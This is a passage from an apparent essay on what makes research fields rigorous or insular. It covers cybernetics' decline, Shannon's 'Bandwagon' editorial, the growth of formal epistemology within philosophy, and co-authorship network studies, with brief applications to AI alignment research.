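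A National Science Foundation grant helped the society establish the *Journal of Cybernetics*. In the early 1970s the society's officers had a dispute with the publisher, which the publisher won in arbitration. The journal continued without the society, which for some years had no control over which papers appeared. Most were on engineering, while the society's members were turning to biology and the social sciences.

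The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and a quarrel among its officers led to a rival association in Philadelphia that lasted a few years. The two then reunited, but the combined society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 the members decided to concentrate almost entirely on "second-order cybernetics", von Foerster's name for an approach that treats the observer as part of the system under study. Membership then fell to about a hundred. Most of the few cybernetics programmes at American universities closed when their founders retired or died.

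### What official support did in the Soviet Union

The Soviet press at first attacked cybernetics. In 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy called it a reactionary pseudoscience that served imperialists and turned workers into extensions of machines. Peters (2012) observes in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that this campaign was mainly anti-American and had little to do with what cyberneticians had written. Stalin seems to have known almost nothing about the subject.

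The government's attitude changed after Stalin's death in 1953, and by 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. The field grew enormously because its scope had widened. Gerovitch describes how it came to include mathematical models and computer simulations of every sort. Some of the newcomers were good scientists who used the label as cover. Followers of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed genetics, so geneticists returned to work under the name "biological cybernetics".

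Such a label protects bad research as well as suppressed research, and nobody had much reason to exclude anyone from Soviet cybernetics. In 1962 Aksel Berg, the admiral and engineer who chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, wanted to extend the council to "practically all of Soviet science". According to the encyclopaedia article *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*, many of the council's researchers were unenthusiastic about the plan.

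Soviet cyberneticians also claimed more than their equipment could deliver. Moscow's Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in 1963 to work out how computers could manage the whole economy, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. CIA analysts identified 350 computer centres that might become parts of a national network, but most had only one machine and no connection to any other. The analysts seem to have taken the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians to be government policy.

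Gerovitch writes in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that Soviet cybernetics had become "a shallow fashionable trend" by the end of the 1960s. Zimirev (2023) is more favorable, crediting the Academy's council with spreading mathematical statistics and computers to other disciplines. Both may be right, since researchers can learn useful methods through a field that has no standards of its own. The government first condemned cybernetics and later promoted it, both largely for political reasons, so an outsider could not have learned much about the field's quality from either decision.

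### Shannon's "bandwagon" editorial

Information theory could have met the same fate as cybernetics. In December 1953, *Fortune* magazine wrote that peace and security might depend more on applying the theory than on Einstein's famous equation. Shannon had seen a draft and asked for a more modest opening, because communication theory was "not in the same league" as relativity or quantum mechanics, but the writer did not tone down the claims. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, recounts this and adds that mentioning information theory was often a shortcut to research funding. One paper of the time recommended the theory to students of birdsong because birds also have to communicate in noisy surroundings.

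In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the information theory group of the Institute of Radio Engineers, published an editorial called "In Which Fields Do We Graze?" He asked whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or concentrate on communication by radio and wire.

Shannon answered in 1956 with "The Bandwagon", a 573-word editorial in the group's journal. He wrote that information theory's reputation had perhaps grown beyond its actual accomplishments, and that its artificial prosperity could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words don't solve every problem. The core of the subject was a branch of mathematics. Shannon thought many of its concepts would prove useful in other sciences, but only through slow work with hypotheses and experiments, not through translating old problems into new words.

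Most of Shannon's advice was for colleagues, who he thought should do more research and less popular explanation. He wanted authors to submit only their best work, after colleagues had criticised it, because a few first-rate papers are better than many half-finished ones. This put much of the quality control before submission, where it added no work for journals. The advice also relied on Shannon's standing. It was harder to accuse him of envy or ignorance than an editor making the same request, because he had invented the subject and stood to gain from the publicity.

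Wiener disagreed, and a few months later he replied in the same journal, asking it to welcome papers that crossed the boundaries of communication theory. The journal did not immediately narrow its scope. In September 1956 it printed papers from a symposium at MIT, including Noam Chomsky's "Three Models for the Description of Language" and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of a computer program that proved theorems in logic. A journal limited to communication by wire and radio would have rejected both, yet linguists and computer scientists still regard them as classics.

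Two years later, Elias (1958), in *Two Famous Papers*, complained about two bad papers that authors kept submitting under different titles. Gallager (2008), in *Peter Elias*, calls Elias probably the most important early researcher in information theory after Shannon. Elias jokingly titled the first bad paper "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author, an engineer or physicist, discovers that psychology and information theory share words such as "noise" and "code", announces that psychology now has a scientific basis, and leaves the details to psychologists. Elias suggested that such authors find a competent psychologist, and that the two spend several years learning from each other before publishing together.

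The second paper stays within engineering. It replaces a hard problem with an unrelated easier one and solves that at great length. In the few cases anyone might care about, its results agree with those Wiener and others had obtained years before. A referee would find no error in such a paper, and a rule about scope wouldn't exclude it. A field of such papers would solve only problems of its own making, a pattern Lakatos would have recognised. Elias rejected this paper as firmly as the one about psychology, so he was asking referees to judge importance as well as subject matter.

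*A Mind at Play* reports that these editorials had the intended effect. Elias's complaint suggests that the effect was slow, since authors were still writing both kinds of paper in 1958. Counting the journal's articles by subject before and after 1956 would test the claim better than relying on people's memories.

### When a narrow scope improves quality

Pierce's retrospect, written 25 years after Shannon's paper, describes a field that produced a lot of bad work at first. He considers most of the papers published on information theory up to 1950, and most of the presentations at a London symposium that year, irrelevant to Shannon's theory. He also places Wiener's *Cybernetics* outside the theory, except for its material on channel capacity.

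One of Pierce's examples is a researcher's 1951 estimate that the ear can take in about 50,000 bits per second and the eye about 4.3 million. Shannon's main theorem concerns how well engineers can do if they are free to choose the code. But nobody can choose the code that the nerves use, and nobody knew much about the source of the messages or what the brain needed from them. The theorem therefore didn't apply, and the numbers looked much too high. Because Pierce knew what the theorem assumed, he could reject the work without deciding whether the study of vision belonged in the field.

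This suggests that a narrow scope helped information theorists because they had a standard for judging the work that remained. The American Society for Cybernetics also narrowed its scope, in 1987, and lost most of its members. It did so by choosing a philosophical point of view, which gave referees no better way to find mistakes. A new journal that limits its subject, as the Alignment Journal does, can expect more reliable reviews if its referees share a way to test papers on that subject.

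Even a narrow field with rigorous proofs can overlook good work. Around 1960 Robert Gallager invented a family of error-correcting codes that engineers largely ignored for thirty years, partly because computers were too slow to use them. The codes were later found to come very close to Shannon's limit. In 1973 Pierce thought that error-correcting codes in general were most useful in rare special cases such as messages from spacecraft, but every mobile phone now depends on them.

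### Why cybernetics declined

Historians and former members have offered several explanations for the decline of cybernetics, but some of the best-known misfortunes came too late to have started it. Peters says that cybernetics had fallen out of fashion in Western universities by 1964. The Biological Computer Laboratory lost its military funding in the early 1970s, when the society also lost its journal, and the rival association appeared at the end of that decade. These events may explain why cybernetics didn't recover.

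The split with artificial intelligence weakened cybernetics but did not end it. In Umpleby's account, people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to build useful programs went separate ways at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and had little to do with each other afterwards. John McCarthy, who organised the conference, later said he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid an association with cybernetics. The new field then competed with cybernetics for students and money. But the Biological Computer Laboratory opened two years after the split and did some of its best work in the late 1960s. The split may also have been a symptom of the field's weakness as well as a cause, since researchers have less reason to leave a field that helps them solve their problems.

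Personal quarrels are a weaker explanation. In the early 1950s Wiener, the field's most famous author, broke with McCulloch, the chairman of its conferences. The break probably did harm in so small a group, but other fields have survived similar disputes. Von Neumann's dislike of Nash's theory, for example, did not stop game theorists from using it. People who share a way of checking results can keep using one another's work even after they stop speaking.

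Umpleby's explanation is that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. Mead, who had helped start the field, said at the society's first conference that she and her colleagues had expected a common language to lead to real interdisciplinary research, but "instead, the whole thing fragmented". According to Eric Dent's doctoral dissertation, which Umpleby cites, each branch of the systems sciences emphasised different basic assumptions, such as self-organisation or the role of the observer. A question central to one branch might therefore not arise in another.

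This disagreement was there from the beginning, so it is consistent with the early date of the decline. But it was also there while the field was growing, and some disciplines last a very long time without agreement. Sociologists have never agreed on fundamentals, but universities keep hiring them because students take sociology courses. Most cybernetics programmes, by contrast, depended on a single enthusiastic professor, and Umpleby notes that established disciplines often see fields like cybernetics as a threat.

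Information theory, like cybernetics, never had many departments of its own, so the lack of them does not by itself explain cybernetics' difficulties. Information theorists worked in electrical engineering departments, which wanted someone to teach the subject because telephone companies and the armed forces had practical uses for it. Cyberneticians had no comparable home for their work on minds and societies. Their work on machines, which Umpleby counts as a branch of electrical engineering, did find a home and is flourishing.

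The most plausible explanation is therefore a combination of two problems. Cyberneticians who worked on minds and societies had no shared way of testing claims, and no established department needed them as teachers. A field can probably survive either problem alone. Shannon's editorial may deserve less credit than it usually gets, because information theory had neither problem when he wrote it.

### Whether cybernetics succeeded by dissolving

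Some admirers reply that cybernetics did not fail, because other disciplines absorbed it. Umpleby traces its founders' work into fields including computer science, robotics, electrical engineering and family therapy. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, David Auerbach argues that the recent success of neural networks vindicates Wiener's view of the mind over that of the early AI researchers who relied on logic and symbols. The BSLS review adds that second-order cybernetics has become a productive source of ideas for philosophers and media scholars in continental Europe.

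The same reply could be made for almost any defunct field, since its members went elsewhere and took their ideas with them. Telling success from failure requires tracing particular ideas. If cybernetics succeeded by dissolving, researchers in other disciplines took an idea from cyberneticians and used it to discover something sooner than they otherwise would have. If it failed, they kept only the words or had to rediscover the idea.

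The strongest example is a model of the brain that McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published in 1943. They treated each nerve cell as a logical device that either fires or doesn't, and showed what networks of these devices can compute. Artificial neural networks descend from this model. But the paper appeared three years before the first Macy conference, so it is better evidence of the founders' talent than of the value of the movement they started.

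Feedback control is a less convincing example. Engineers at Bell Laboratories had worked out much of the mathematics of feedback by the early 1930s, and would have gone on using it even if Wiener had never written his book. Family therapists did take ideas from second-order cybernetics in the late 1970s, but one would want evidence that their patients did better as a result before counting this as a success.

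According to Umpleby's own history, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who study complex systems, have reinvented several key ideas of cybernetics and rarely refer to the earlier work. Umpleby blames the lack of university programmes. Without courses or textbooks, nobody had taught the next generation what cyberneticians had tried, including the ideas that hadn't worked.

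## Formal epistemology inside academic philosophy

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. Formal epistemology uses probability, logic and decision theory to study rational belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015), formal epistemologists often start from the same questions as other epistemologists, such as what separates science from pseudoscience, but use mathematics to answer them. They mostly worked in philosophy departments, which already taught logic and wanted people who were good at it, whereas cyberneticians who worked on minds and societies had no established department that needed them.

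### A bet that tests a claim about belief

Suppose Anna is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. Most people would agree that something is wrong with her beliefs, but it is harder to say what. One answer uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose money.

Imagine one ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If Anna is 60% confident in each outcome, 60 cents should seem to her a fair price for each ticket, whether she is buying or selling. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she were only 40% confident in each outcome, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents. In general, if her prices in dollars are a and b, buying both tickets leaves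 her with

1 − (a + b)

dollars, and selling both leaves her with (a + b) − 1. She avoids a certain loss in both cases only if a + b = 1.

The standard theory of probability has three axioms. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Together they imply that Anna's two figures should add up to 100%. Dutch book theorems extend the example to every violation of the axioms by showing that anyone who bets according to degrees of confidence that break them will accept some set of bets that must lose overall. These theorems support the philosophical claim that rational belief obeys the laws of probability with an argument that readers can check line by line.

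A critic can still object that losing money may show only that Anna's beliefs are bad for her finances, whereas epistemologists wanted to know what is wrong with them as beliefs. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that doesn't involve money. If we count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, we can measure Anna's error by the squared distance between her confidence and the truth. If it rains, her total error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Had she been 50% confident in each outcome, her error would have been 0.50 in either case, so her beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be whether or not it rains. Joyce proved a general version of this result, but his proof needs assumptions about how to measure error that philosophers still dispute.

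Obeying the axioms doesn't settle what anyone should believe. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed tails nine times in a row. If Anna began by giving the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, she must now give tails on the tenth toss a probability of 1/2, as if she had learned nothing. Carnap, whose programme Lakatos considered degenerating, proposed giving the same probability to each possible number of tails from 0 to 10. Ten tails in a row then starts with a probability of 1/11. Nine tails followed by a head starts with only 1/110, because ten different sequences contain exactly one head and have to share 1/11 between them. After nine tails, the probability of a tenth is

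(1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1/110) = 10/11.

Both starting points obey the axioms, so no Dutch book can be made against either. Objectivists hold that only one starting point, or very nearly only one, is rational, while subjectivists think that both are. Formal epistemologists have not resolved this dispute, although it affects almost any conclusion they draw from evidence. Like game theorists, they can agree that a theorem is true but disagree about what it shows.

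### How the field organised itself

The field's oldest conference series began outside philosophy. In *Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning About Knowledge* (1985), a call for papers, the IBM computer scientist Joseph Halpern wrote that philosophers had traditionally done most of the research on reasoning about knowledge, but that it had turned out to matter for artificial intelligence, cryptography and other parts of computer science. He wanted philosophers and computer scientists to meet with linguists and economists near Monterey, California, in March 1986. An eight-member committee, including the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason, selected papers from abstracts of up to ten pages.

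Only invited guests and researchers with accepted papers could attend, so the meeting was nearly as closed as the Macy conferences on cybernetics. But any researcher could submit an abstract, and the organisers published a volume of papers from the start. The online computer science bibliography dblp, in *1st TARK 1986*, lists contributions by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, the linguist Fred Landman and the AI researcher Robert Moore. The organisers later changed the name to Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), and held the nineteenth conference in Oxford in 2023, according to dblp's *Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK)*. Halpern's list of topics already included reasoners with limited computing power, on which Garrabrant and colleagues presented work at the 2017 conference.

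Philosophers had their own meeting from May 2004, when the Formal Epistemology Workshop began in Berkeley. Its early organisers included Branden Fitelson at Berkeley and Sahotra Sarkar at the University of Texas at Austin. A notice for the 2006 meeting, ILLC's *Third Annual Austin-Berkeley-CMU Formal Epistemology Workshop*, describes small, focused meetings with tutorials for graduate students. (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.)

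The organisers built criticism into the programme. The Formal Epistemology Workshop's *FEW 2004 Schedule* (2004) lists ten papers, each with a named commentator, besides the keynote address and the tutorials. The workshop's *FEW 2006 Schedule* (2006) allots about 45 minutes to the speaker, 15 to the commentator and 30 to audience discussion, so half of each session went to responses. The organisers also put many of the papers and commentaries online, where readers could see the objections alongside the work. This was close to the signed, public reports that Whewell had proposed in 1831.

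Commenting on papers also trained new critics. Kenny Easwaran, then a graduate student at Berkeley, commented on a paper by Brian Weatherson in 2004. The next year he presented a paper on conditional probability, and Alan Hájek, an established expert on that subject, commented on it. By 2011 Easwaran was helping to organise the workshop at the University of Southern California. Students of game theory learned to criticise proofs in much the same way in Tucker's seminar.

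The commentators came from a small circle, which was a weakness of the arrangement. Hájek, Easwaran and Peter Vranas each appeared as both speaker and commentator in the first three years. People who have chosen the same methods can readily find a mistake in a derivation, but they are less likely to ask whether the derivation was worth doing. The organisers partly made up for this with their choice of guests. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemologist from Oxford, was the keynote speaker in 2006, and his talk was titled "Why Epistemology Can't be Operationalized". Deborah Mayo, a prominent critic of Bayesian accounts of science, gave a keynote lecture in 2011.

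Selection gradually became more formal. In 2011, authors emailed full papers to Fitelson, according to the Formal Epistemology Workshop's *FEW 2011*. By 2015, the organisers were asking for papers prepared for anonymous review, according to ILLC's *12th Annual Formal Epistemology Workshop (FEW 2015)*. They still ask for this in the Formal Epistemology Workshop's call for its 2027 meeting in Hong Kong, where they will accept papers of up to 6,000 words and invite volunteers to comment.

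Research centres came later. Carnegie Mellon University's *Center for Formal Epistemology* dates from October 2009 and has offered visiting fellowships, graduate exchanges and a summer school for prospective graduate students. Its affiliated seminar was still meeting in spring 2026, according to Zaffora Blando's *Pittsburgh Formal Epistemology Workshop*. The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, at Ludwig Maximilian University, sponsored the 2012 workshop. Stephan Hartmann, who taught the tutorials on Bayesian networks in Berkeley in 2004, later worked at the Munich centre.

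### Publishing in other people's journals

Formal epistemologists relied mainly on existing philosophy journals. The workshop's organisers placed some of its papers in special issues of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* and *Erkenntnis*. Kvanvig's *CFP* announced the *Erkenntnis* issue before the 2012 meeting, and the philosopher Vincenzo Crupi later listed the issue's twelve authors. These special issues reached the journals' ordinary readers, many of whom would not have subscribed to a journal of formal epistemology.

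Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* uses a computer model to sort articles from leading philosophy journals between 1876 and 2013 into topics. Its chapter *Formal Epistemology* counts 375 articles on the topic, about 1.2% of the total, with the most in 2012. Since 1980 the growth has come mainly from journals that cover all of philosophy, such as *Mind*, the *Philosophical Review* and *Noûs*. Their editors had to choose these papers over papers on ethics or the mind, so publication there is better evidence of integration than publication in a specialist journal. The figures don't cover work in conference proceedings or computer science journals.

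Some of the growth probably came from relabelling existing work. Weatherson recalls working as a graduate student on probabilistic models of rational agents, and thinking of this as a mixture of philosophy of science and philosophy of language. When applying for jobs, Weatherson decided to call it epistemology and "see if I get away with it". About twenty years later, nobody in that position would worry about using the label. The name helped by connecting the work to a subject that departments already hired for, as the label "economic sociology" had done for sociologists.

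Formal epistemologists produced their field's main reference book themselves, but only in 2019, fifteen years after the first workshop. Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg edited The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology with no budget, and the PhilPapers Foundation, which runs a large index of philosophical writing, published it free online. The first six chapters concern degrees of belief, and the rest cover other ways to represent what a person believes. The editors regretted that it had no chapter on social epistemology, the study of how people form beliefs together.

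### Counting formal methods in a general journal

*Changing Use of Formal Methods in Philosophy*, by Fletcher, Knobe and colleagues, has the best count of how far such methods have spread. They chose *Philosophical Studies* because it was a respected general journal that published many papers. Their final sample was all 909 of its research articles from 2005, 2007, 2009, 2015, 2017 and 2019.

Philosophy students first screened the articles for formal methods that contributed to the argument. Calling somebody "person p" did not count, because an ordinary name would have done as well. The students passed 223 articles to the four researchers. Two researchers classified each article independently, and a third settled disagreements. They put logic and set theory into one family, and probability theory, statistics, causal modelling, and decision and game theory into another. Pairs of classifiers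 agreed about each family more than 90% of the time. The researchers judged that 191 of the 223 articles used formal methods.

| Family of methods | 2005–2009 (370 articles) | 2015–2019 (539 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57 (15.4%) | 79 (14.7%) |
| Probability | 11 (3.0%) | 50 (9.3%) |

The share of articles that used logic hardly changed, while the share that used probabilistic methods tripled. An article could count in both groups. Decision and game theory grew most, to about six times its earlier share, and was the only method whose rise was statistically significant by itself. The other three probabilistic methods rose significantly only as a group. The share of articles that used at least one formal method did not change significantly.

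Formal epistemology can explain only part of this. The number of epistemology articles using probability theory rose from 4 in the earlier years to 14 in the later ones, but probabilistic methods also spread in action theory and the philosophy of mind, where some of the new papers reported experiments. Fletcher and colleagues note that psychologists and AI researchers had turned towards probability at about the same time. Philosophers may have been following a much wider trend that would have reached them without any workshop. The counts are small and all come from one journal. They show that by the late 2010s the editors of a leading general journal regularly accepted arguments that depended on probability, but they don't measure the quality of those arguments.

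### Whether the models leave out the interesting questions

Critics suspect that formal epistemologists change the subject. *Formal Representations of Belief*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry generally sympathetic to the field, describes how this can happen. Researchers who adopt a mathematical framework may find that it cannot express some of the questions they began with. They are then tempted to dismiss those questions as senseless or uninteresting, and in the worst cases the work becomes shallow or evasive. Elias complained in 1958 about a similar habit among information theorists.

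Most of the models assume, for example, that a rational person is certain of everything that follows from what she knows. Suppose Anna knows what a prime number is but hasn't checked whether 1,000,003 is prime. It is, and these models imply that she should already be certain of it. They don't help an epistemologist who wants to know how confident Anna should be before she does the arithmetic. People are in Anna's position all the time, so this idealisation removes a large part of the original subject.

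One reply is that formal epistemologists can relax an idealisation after learning what follows from it. Philosophers have been proposing ways to relax this one since at least 1967. The encyclopedia also recommends moving between frameworks and remembering why people adopted each one, since a question that is hard to see in one framework may be easy to state in another.

The most persuasive reply is that mathematics can reveal mistakes that informal argument missed. In the 1920s the French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that a general claim gains support from each of its instances, so that every black raven supports "all ravens are black". This seems obvious, but in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good described a case in which it is false. Suppose there are only two possibilities:

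- There are 100 ravens, all of them black, and a million other things.
- There are 1,000 ravens, 999 of them black, and a million other things.

Anna considers these two cases equally likely, picks an object at random and finds that it is a black raven. The chance of that was about 1 in 10,000 in the first case and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence that all ravens are black should fall from 50% to about 9%. Finding a raven at all suggests that ravens are common, and in this example they are common only if one of them isn't black. Formal epistemologists did not make up Nicod's principle as a puzzle for themselves. Anyone who still defends it must find a fault in the arithmetic or restrict the principle.

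One good example can't show what the typical paper is like. A referee can confirm that a theorem about degrees of belief is correct and new, but may find it awkward to add that the theorem wasn't needed. The commentators at the workshop were freer to say so, but nobody seems to have studied how often they did.

Mayo has a different objection, about what the theory is for. *Bayesian philosophers vs Bayesian statisticians* (2021), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, replies to Jon Williamson, a philosopher who had presented a paper at the 2006 workshop. Mayo argues that Bayesian epistemology and the philosophy of statistics are radically different projects, and that quarrels over statistics have obscured what statistical methods can teach philosophers about learning from data. If this is right, a theory of coherent belief could be sound without showing whether an experiment was well designed.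 A Bayesian could reasonably answer that the theory was never meant to replace experimental design, but this answer gives up some of the ambition that made the theory exciting.

Formal and traditional epistemologists have kept talking to each other, whereas most critics of cybernetics did not keep engaging with that field. In 2010 the workshop's organisers devoted one day each to connecting formal epistemology with traditional epistemology, with philosophy of science, and with logic and the philosophy of language. At a 2026 University of Oxford conference called *Epistemology: Normal Meets Formal*, six other epistemologists responded to Pettigrew's manuscript on the value of information. The subtitle's joking contrast between "normal" and "formal" suggests that the division remains.

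### Why joining a discipline was easier than founding one

Formal epistemologists worked in existing university jobs, so they didn't have to persuade a university to create new ones. The Formal Epistemology Workshop's *FEW 2005 Schedule* (2005) lists affiliations for most of the speakers, nearly all of them universities. Fitelson's CV lists posts in the philosophy departments of Stanford and San José State from before the workshop began. Departments employed these people to teach logic, philosophy of science and other standard courses, which they could have kept teaching if formal epistemology had gone out of fashion.

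This made the field cheap to run. In 2011 the organisers offered $250 towards travel for each graduate student who presented or commented. Game theory had needed the Navy and the Air Force to pay for specialists whom few economics departments wanted. Frickel and Gross propose that movements do better with access to key resources. Formal epistemology fits this proposition, but it is unusual in that its members already had most of the resources they needed. They also met so little organised resistance that Frickel and Gross might not count them as a movement.

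Philosophers could judge the work too. Philosophy graduate programmes had traditionally required logic courses, and articles that used logic were already common in *Philosophical Studies* when the workshop began. A referee who had never published on probability could usually still follow a proof from three axioms. The discipline also valued argument for its own sake, so an author didn't have to promise a better prediction or a useful device, whereas economists in 1950 had expected more of game theory. The conflict Hambrick and Chen describe between looking different and looking familiar hardly arose, because formal epistemologists could present their work as a better way to do what philosophers already did.

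The drawback was that philosophers decided which results mattered. This suited people who wanted to answer philosophical questions. It would suit a group with a practical goal less well, because the results that interest philosophers may not be the ones that help with that goal.

Formal epistemology is poor evidence about researchers outside universities because it had so few of them. An independent researcher can submit a paper for anonymous review, and some alignment researchers have published on decision theory in philosophy journals. But a lecturer who spends two years revising a paper is paid throughout and can count the publication towards promotion, while someone on a one-year grant may run out of money before the referees reply. The lecturer also has colleagues who know what the journal's referees will object to. Journals could help by publishing acceptance rates and waiting times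 for authors with and without university posts.

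## Network studies and interviews on insularity

A field is insular to the degree that its members cite, work with and judge one another rather than outsiders. Formal epistemologists met, published and found jobs among other philosophers, so people outside their field could easily see and criticise their work. Critics of AI safety research say that researchers in that field have much less contact with outsiders.

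A field can be insular in one of these ways and open in another. Game theorists in Tucker's seminar at Princeton worked closely together, but mathematicians with no special interest in games judged their proofs. Researchers measuring insularity must therefore choose which kind of tie to count. Most count co-authored papers, because author lists are public and reviewers' names usually aren't.

### An index and its baseline

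One simple measure is the external-internal index. If E is the number of ties between a member of the field and an outsider, and I is the number of ties between two members, the index is

(E − I) / (E + I).

The E-I index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. A small field with 80 internal and 20 external ties scores (20 − 80)/100 = −0.6.

That figure means little unless it is compared with the score that random collaboration would produce in a field of the same size. Suppose the field has 100 members in a wider community of 10,000 researchers. Only about 0.5% of the possible pairs that include a member join two members, so random collaboration would give an index of about +0.99, and a score of −0.6 would be far more insular than chance. But if the field has 900 members in a community of 1,000, about 82% of those pairs are internal and random collaboration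 would give about −0.64, so a score of −0.6 would be slightly more open than chance.

How insular a field looks also depends on the wider community it is compared with. Alignment theorists will look more insular when that community is all the world's mathematicians than when it is the few hundred people who work on neighbouring problems.

Random pairing is a crude baseline because some people write far more papers than others. A better method is to keep the real network, shuffle the group labels, and recount the collaborations within each group. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applies this method to computer scientists. White, East Asian and Indian authors each collaborated within their own group more than chance would predict. The same test did not confirm some earlier reports that men prefer to write with men, possibly because the earlier researchers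 had not accounted for network structure.

### How scattered groups become one field

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009), mapped co-authorship in eight research fields as they grew. Seven of the fields became established. The eighth was cold fusion, which drew wide attention in 1989 when two chemists in Utah announced they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result.

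The team collected each field's publications through keyword and citation searches, asked experts to check the lists, and drew a link between any two authors who had published together in the field. They found that the number of links L grows with the number of authors N roughly as

L = A × N^α,

where A and α are constants for each field. If α is 1, the number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is greater than 1, authors become better connected. For example, α was 1.38 for cosmological inflation, a theory of the very early universe. When the number of authors doubled, the number of links per author therefore rose by a factor of 2^0.38, or about 30%.

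The exponents below come from *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a project report on the same eight fields. The last column shows roughly how many authors each field had when its scattered groups joined into one network. These estimates come from *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015).

| Field | α | Change in links per author when authors double | Authors when groups joined |
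|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30% | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | +28% | 915 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | +16% | 228 |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | +16% | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13% | 157 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | +9% | 61 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% | 18 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | −1% | Never joined |

A new field typically starts as several groups that publish separately. A young researcher who moves from one group to another and publishes with both connects the two. After enough such moves, most researchers belong to a single network, connected by chains of co-authors. Near that point, according to the 2015 paper, the network looks like a string of close-knit groups, each linked to the next by only a few people. It is therefore normal for a young field to rely on a few people to connect its groups.

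The 1,637 authors who wrote about cold fusion never formed a network of this kind. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that they had no solid experiment or concept to share, so their work remained a collection of small, separate efforts. That is plausible, but scientists who doubted the Utah result also had good reason not to collaborate with people who believed it. With only one failed field in the sample, nobody can tell which mattered more. H5N1 influenza research had an exponent almost as low, because public fear of a pandemic drew people in before they had many methods of their own.

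Quantum computing offers better evidence that shared ideas come before connections between authors, because it allows a comparison within one field. Before 1994–95 the field had no unified framework, and its authors did not become better connected as their number slowly grew. They became better connected after researchers found important quantum algorithms, but something else, such as funding, may have changed at the same time.

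Bettencourt and Kaiser think joining up is probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient, since the network of everyone who holds a US patent joins up in a similar way without being a field. They also suggest that physicists have higher exponents than biomedical researchers partly because physics postdocs are shorter, so young physicists move between groups more often. If so, theorists who stay at one non-profit for years would have few links for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

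All of these figures describe ties inside a field. A closed community whose members all coauthor with one another would pass the test, so the test can show that a field has become cohesive but not that it is open. It also gives no general size at which a field should have become connected. The 2015 paper's estimates range from 18 authors to 6,285 (for sustainability science), so forty alignment theorists in scattered groups could be at an early stage or stalled.

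### Which new ideas spread

The best evidence on ties beyond a close circle comes from Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*. They used software to pick out distinctive phrases in the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles in the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. They then followed the 56,540 phrases that first appeared between 1993 and 2016. These included "dark energy", but also "Harry Potter" and "Hurricane Katrina", which are new topics rather than new theories.

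For each idea in each year, they looked at who was using it and which other terms appeared with it, then predicted how many articles would use it the following year. They measured insularity as the share of possible pairs among the idea's current authors that had written together in the previous ten years. The average is about 20%, so in a group of ten authors, about 9 of the 45 possible pairs would have written together.

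The table gives the predicted change in the next year's articles when each measure rises by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) and the others stay the same.

| Measure | Change in articles |
|---|---|
| The idea keeps appearing with the same other terms | +53% |
| Those terms belong to one closely related area | +25% |
| Those terms are themselves prominent | +15% |
| Its authors are prominent | +5% |
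| The same authors keep using it | +2% |
| Its authors have already worked with one another | −15% |

For the idea with ten authors, the last row compares 9 pairs of past collaborators with about 21 pairs. Ideas that circulate among people who already know one another spread less, but how people use an idea is much more strongly associated with its spread. This is mildly encouraging for alignment researchers who spend years settling what a term such as "agent" should mean.

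None of this proves that open groups cause ideas to spread. Cheng and colleagues measured the ties among an idea's authors before they counted later articles, and the results held when they waited two or three years instead of one. But popular ideas tend to stay popular, and as more people write about an idea, a smaller share of them are likely to have worked together. Ten people can all have worked with each other, but 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs, too many for all of them to have worked together. A useful idea would also attract strangers and spread even if open groups had no effect. An experiment would have to assign ideas at random to open and closed groups, which nobody can do on this scale.

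Spread is also different from truth. The caloric theory of heat reached many competent experimenters and was still wrong.

### Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

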